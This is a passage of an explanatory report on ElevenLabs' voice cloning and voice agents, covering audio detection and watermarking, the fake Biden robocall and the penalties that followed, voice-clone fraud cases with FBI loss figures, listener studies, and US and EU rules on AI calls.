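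ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* now lists 99% precision and 80% recall for the classifier on unmodified files. The precision figure means that 99% of the clips it flagged in testing came from ElevenLabs, though this share depends heavily on how many of the test clips were the company's. The recall figure means that it misses one in five ElevenLabs clips.

A hypothetical classifier detects 99% of ElevenLabs clips and wrongly flags 1% of all others. A newsroom gives it 10,000 clips, of which 100 are from ElevenLabs. It correctly flags 99 of those and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so a flagged clip has only a 50% chance of being from ElevenLabs. If half of the 10,000 clips had come from ElevenLabs, it would have flagged 4,950 correctly and 50 wrongly, and that chance would have been 99%. Real recordings of politicians greatly outnumber fakes, so a newsroom should treat a positive result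 as a reason to investigate.

ElevenLabs also describes the classifier as a "legacy tool" that works only on audio from the company's older speech models. It could therefore miss cloned speech generated with a newer model.

Signed metadata is more precise. C2PA, an open industry standard, attaches a record of origin to a file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. But the record is separate from the sound, so converting the file or uploading it to a website that strips metadata can remove it.

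In June 2026 ElevenLabs began using SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind that is hidden in the sound itself. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, says the watermark survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. A free tool called the Audio Detector checks for the watermark and, if it finds none, uses the classifier instead.

Developers have also been able to check for the watermark from their own software since 17 November, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes*. Fora Soft adds that a positive result includes the model and the time of generation. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* acknowledges that Google's detection tools cannot yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks. People therefore need to suspect that audio came from ElevenLabs before they know where to check it.

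ElevenLabs began watermarking with text-to-speech for free users, who cannot clone voices. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* also lists "select paid features" and describes a plan to cover every subscription and audio product during July. If ElevenLabs kept to that plan, most new clones should now have a watermark. Older audio does not, and neither does most audio from other companies' models on the platform, so a clip without a watermark could still be a clone.

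### Saved files and live calls

C2PA metadata can stay attached to a voice message sent as a file, but it does not reach the listener on a live phone call, who receives only a stream of sound. A watermark could travel with the sound, but ElevenLabs' account of the rollout does not mention agent calls. The plan to cover all audio products and the EU deadline of 2 December 2026 for marking the output of existing systems both suggest that these calls are included. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* reports that Google already watermarks live translated speech, so there seems to be no technical reason to leave them out.

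It is also unclear whether the watermark survives a phone line. Google DeepMind says it withstands added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Traditional phone calls degrade audio more harshly, cutting out the highest and lowest frequencies and compressing the rest until it is just clear enough to understand. This might remove some or all of the watermark. A simple test would be to place watermarked agent calls over several phone networks, record them at the other end and run the recordings through the detector.

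Even a watermark that survived would not warn the person on the phone. They would have to record the call and upload it, and by then they might have sent the money. A warning during the call would require detection software running on the line. ElevenLabs is helping Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, improve such tools, but Reality Defender's customers are mainly large businesses and governments.

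### Measures for the 2026 elections

On 24 July 2026, ElevenLabs set out its plans for the year's elections, which it updated on 5 October. It said it would add more no-go voices as new campaigns began, which matters because a candidate may be almost unknown a few months before a vote. It also works with a Californian task force against scams that use technology. The company gives no figures for blocked clones or banned accounts, so it is hard to judge how well these measures worked.

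In Brazil, ElevenLabs signed a memorandum with the Superior Electoral Court and joined the court's programme against election misinformation. It also supplies the voice for the court's online assistant, which answers voters' questions. The company promised to train journalists from Comprova, a fact-checking coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to use the AI Speech Classifier and other detection tools. For audio from ElevenLabs' newer models, the journalists will need the watermark detector.

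## What harm have cloned voices and AI callers done, and what does the law say?

Political operatives and fraudsters have used cloned voices to discourage people from voting and to steal money. In the best-documented cases, they played a recording or talked to the victim themselves, with no sign that a voice agent conducted the call. Researchers and reporters have tied ElevenLabs' technology to one of these abuses, a fake message from President Joe Biden in January 2024.

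A voice agent could hold many conversations at once and reply to each person. A recorded message in a cloned voice can reach thousands of people but cannot answer their questions. A human scammer can play a cloned clip and then handle the conversation, but only with one victim at a time.

### The fake Biden robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall, an automatic call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. In a voice that sounded like Biden's, the call told them to "save your vote for the November election", though people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. It also claimed that voting that Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump.

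The *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how this happened. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it to an acquaintance who knew about AI at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the audio back by 10:13.

The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who told his story in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). Carpenter said that making the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer and his father paid $150 for it. Carpenter had already imitated Senator Lindsey Graham's voice in two jobs for Kramer, apparently for polling calls. He said he believed the campaigns had authorised the voices. NBC News does not name the tool used to make the Graham audio.

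Kramer also chose a false caller ID, the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was urging people to write in Biden's name on the ballot. A telemarketing firm, Voice Broadcasting, added a line telling people to ring that number to stop the calls, so complaints would go to the former chair. The firm had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening, less than an hour after the planned start.

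Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but NBC News found no evidence that the Phillips campaign directed the calls. Kramer told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune (2024), that the aim was to "wake up the whole country" to the dangers of AI. But after the first news report, Kramer sent Carpenter a link to it with the message "Shhhhhhh" and, by Carpenter's account, asked him to delete their emails. Kramer said the plan had been to stay quiet until after the South Carolina primary.

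### Tracing the voice to ElevenLabs

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, was the first to link the audio to ElevenLabs. Its researchers removed noise and silence, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared these with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems, according to *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The researchers concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs.

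When Bloomberg's reporters uploaded the recording of the phone call to ElevenLabs' own AI Speech Classifier, it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs. It gave an 84% match for the version Pindrop had cleaned. The voice was the same in both files, so a low score on a phone recording is poor evidence that ElevenLabs was not involved. The 84% result is not fully independent of Pindrop's finding, since Pindrop had prepared the file.

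Better evidence came a month later, when Carpenter gave NBC News what he said was the original file and said he had made it with ElevenLabs. By then ElevenLabs had suspended the account, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Murphy and colleagues. The company declined to discuss the incident. Carpenter showed NBC News the notice closing his account, but he also used ElevenLabs to demonstrate the method on a reporter's voice, so the ban apparently did not keep him off the service for long.

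ElevenLabs launched its agents platform ten months after these calls. The robocall was a fixed recording with an option to press two to opt out, so it required only ordinary text-to-speech and a firm willing to place the calls.

### Fines, judgments and an acquittal

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID, not the cloned voice, although the agency treated the clone as a possible sign of intent to deceive. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. It had wrongly given them the highest caller-ID rating, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

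New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is hard to tell which part of the prosecution's case the jury rejected.

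The League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, did better in a civil suit it brought with its state branch and three voters. In a *Consent Judgment* (2025), Voice Broadcasting and its sister company Life Corporation acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". A federal court then ruled against Kramer under the Voting Rights Act, two state laws and the main federal law on robocalls. It awarded damages to the three voters and barred Kramer from similar campaigns nationwide.

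The League of Women Voters called the ruling a critical precedent. But the judge ruled by default because Kramer never appeared in court. A future defendant who contests the same claims may fare better.

### A mayor's calls in his own cloned voice

A few months before the New Hampshire calls, New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, sent robocalls in a clone of his own voice. The calls promoted city hiring events in languages such as Mandarin and Yiddish, though Adams speaks only English. NBC New York reports that Adams announced he had hired ElevenLabs. The Decoder, a technology news site, identifies the tool as ElevenLabs' Voice Lab and puts the cost at about $32,000.

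These were also recorded messages, but the speaker had agreed to the clone and the jobs were real. The Associated Press (2023) found, however, that the calls did not disclose the use of AI or that Adams speaks only English, and Adams said people stopped him in the street because they thought he spoke Mandarin. Checking a speaker's consent, as ElevenLabs does for its professional clones, would not have prevented this misunderstanding.

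### Cloned voices in fraud

In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail that seemed to come from Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office. It was part of a wave of scams in which callers tell people they have missed jury duty or face arrest. Sheriff Chris Blackmon said the scammers had cloned Moser's voice and used his picture (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*).

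This was probably a recorded message. The evidence that the voice was cloned is the sheriff's statement, which was presumably based on colleagues thinking it sounded like Moser's. Cole mentions no forensic analysis or particular tool. Reports of similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania do not explicitly mention cloning, only that the callers sometimes sound like local officers. A good mimic, or a caller with the right accent, might give the same impression.

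In May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, and told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like her daughter in a panic, apologising and saying she loved her. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, though her daughter had been at work all day.

Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, presents this as a cloning case, but the evidence is the mother's recognition of the voice. That is some evidence, since a mother knows her daughter's voice well, but the clip was short and full of panic, and the caller had already told her whose voice to expect. Another woman's crying could perhaps have fooled her too. No source names the software, so there is no basis for connecting ElevenLabs to the case.

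Businesses have lost far more. In February 2026, scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner, and a private bank transferred $108 million, according to Cole. In Hong Kong in 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid about $25.6 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and fake colleagues. The worker had suspected phishing until the others on the call looked and sounded right. Neither account identifies the tool used. Cole does not describe how the scammers used the partner's voice, so that case could have involved a recording or a live caller.

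### How much money do people lose?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints with a reported connection to AI in 2025, with losses of $893.3 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that no earlier edition gave these figures separately. Most of the losses came from scams other than voice cloning, though news stories about voice cloning often quote the total.

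Investment scams account for $632 million, or about 71% of the total. The FBI describes criminals using AI to write thousands of different conversations and to make fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives. Some of these scams therefore include a cloned voice, but the report does not separate them from those that used only text or fake profiles. Scams in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a business's payment add $30 million, and the report does not show how many of those used a cloned voice either.

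The reported category closest to the false kidnapping is "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them. Even this figure is an imprecise measure of losses to voice cloning, because a scammer can pose as a crying grandchild without cloning a voice.

The count also depends on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. Complaints about people posing as government officials, as in the Florida case, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 32,424, with losses of $798 million. Only 260 of these complaints mentioned AI, and they account for $7 million of the losses. This could be because AI plays a small part in these scams or because victims rarely recognise it.

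A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance suggests a much larger problem. Arshad reports that it estimated 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025, and that 12% of the scams people described involved AI or a deepfake. If each victim described one scam, about 1.8 million people lost money to scams involving AI, some 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. Most victims probably never contact the FBI, which would explain much of the gap. But respondents may also blame AI when a scam was merely convincing, and Gallup's figure covers text, images and video as well as voices.

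### Can people hear the difference?

Two listener studies from 2025 tested clones made with ElevenLabs' software. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid asked participants whether two recordings came from the same person. When one was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, participants said yes about 80% of the time. In a separate task, participants identified AI voices as artificial about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

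In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues asked people to label voices as human or AI. Participants labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, which means they mistook more than a third of the real voices for AI. Someone who becomes suspicious of every odd-sounding call will therefore hang up on real relatives too.

Both studies probably understate the risk from current software, since ElevenLabs and its competitors have released newer models. Participants were also told to listen for fakes, while Del Mastro had no warning and believed her daughter was in danger. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less wary when a voice resembles one they know.

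For this reason, the usual advice is to verify a caller by something other than the sound of their voice. Hyun recommends that families agree on a code word. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends checking any unexpected request for money through a phone number or app you already trust. Calling back would have worked in Martinez, where the daughter answered as soon as her mother called.

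### What would an agent add for a fraudster?

Fraudsters can reach many people without an AI agent. The New Hampshire calls reached thousands of homes in about an hour with one recording. But a recording cannot answer "Which hospital are you in?" or talk a doubtful victim through a bank transfer. Scammers have so far needed human callers for that, who are expensive and can be arrested.

The FBI associates fake technical support and government impersonation with call centres. According to its report, these two types of fraud led to more than 80,000 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses in 2025. That December, a raid in Noida, India, led to six arrests over a network that had deceived more than 600 Americans. An AI agent could do some of the talking in such an operation, at any hour and in several languages.

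It would also be cheap. At the price of ElevenLabs' newest agents, the five hours that the caller spent with Del Mastro would cost about $24, plus phone charges, compared with the $5,400 she sent. Agents still fail many complicated customer-service tasks, which is a bigger problem for a bank that needs nearly every call to go right than for a fraudster who makes money if one call in a hundred succeeds.

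The documented cases do not yet show this happening in phone calls. The Florida case involved a voicemail, the Martinez case a man with a clip, and the New Hampshire case a recording. The FBI's account of investment fraud is closer, since criminals there already use AI to keep up large numbers of conversations, mostly in writing. Moving from text to speech does not seem a large step. Victims may also be unable to tell an agent from a person, in which case some agent calls could be recorded as ordinary fraud.

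A fraudster might also avoid commercial platforms like ElevenLabs, which can trace audio to an account, and instead build an agent from freely available models that no company monitors.

### American rules on AI calls

The main American law on robocalls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling released on 8 February, confirmed that AI voices, including clones, count as artificial. The FCC had been considering the question since November 2023, but the ruling came less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls.

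Anyone who places a call with an AI voice therefore needs the prior consent of the person they call, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. Because of the Act and the FCC's rules, ElevenLabs advises its customers to get written consent for marketing calls and to name the company at the start. Marketing calls must also offer a way to opt out of further calls.

The ruling also rejects any exception for technology presented as "the equivalent of a live agent", so a company must follow the consent rules even if its agent converses like an employee. The rules apply only to outgoing calls, so a clinic whose agent only answers the phone does not need consent under them.

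The ruling requires consent from the person who picks up, not from the person whose voice was cloned, and it does not require callers to disclose that a voice is artificial. In August 2024 the FCC published a proposal under the same title that would define AI-generated calls and require more openness about them. The proposal would bind callers only if the commission adopted it.

The FCC's ruling has carried less weight in private lawsuits since June 2025, when the US Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A company could argue that the Act's 1991 wording does not cover conversational agents. It would probably struggle, because in 2023 a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence".

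### The European duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers incoming and outgoing calls. Organisations that use deepfake audio must also disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions. Calls like Adams's would therefore need a disclosure in the EU, even though the speaker had agreed to the clone.

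### Who is liable?

In the United States, the law mainly targets the caller. The FCC's ruling requires whoever initiates the call to obtain consent, and it does not discuss companies that supply the voice. After the New Hampshire calls, the FCC penalised Kramer and Lingo, and the League sued both, along with Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in that suit.

Those companies carried or placed the calls, whereas ElevenLabs only supplied software that made an audio file. Its agents platform is more closely involved, since it can start calls from a customer's list and conduct them. A court might still treat the customer as the caller, because the customer chooses whom to call and what the agent should do. The argument for holding ElevenLabs responsible would be stronger if the company knew about illegal calls and let them continue.

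EU law requires the provider of an AI system to make sure an agent reveals that it is AI, and requires the organisation using the system to disclose deepfakes. ElevenLabs supplies the platform and its customers build the finished agents, so which of them is the provider may depend on who puts the agent into service and under whose name.
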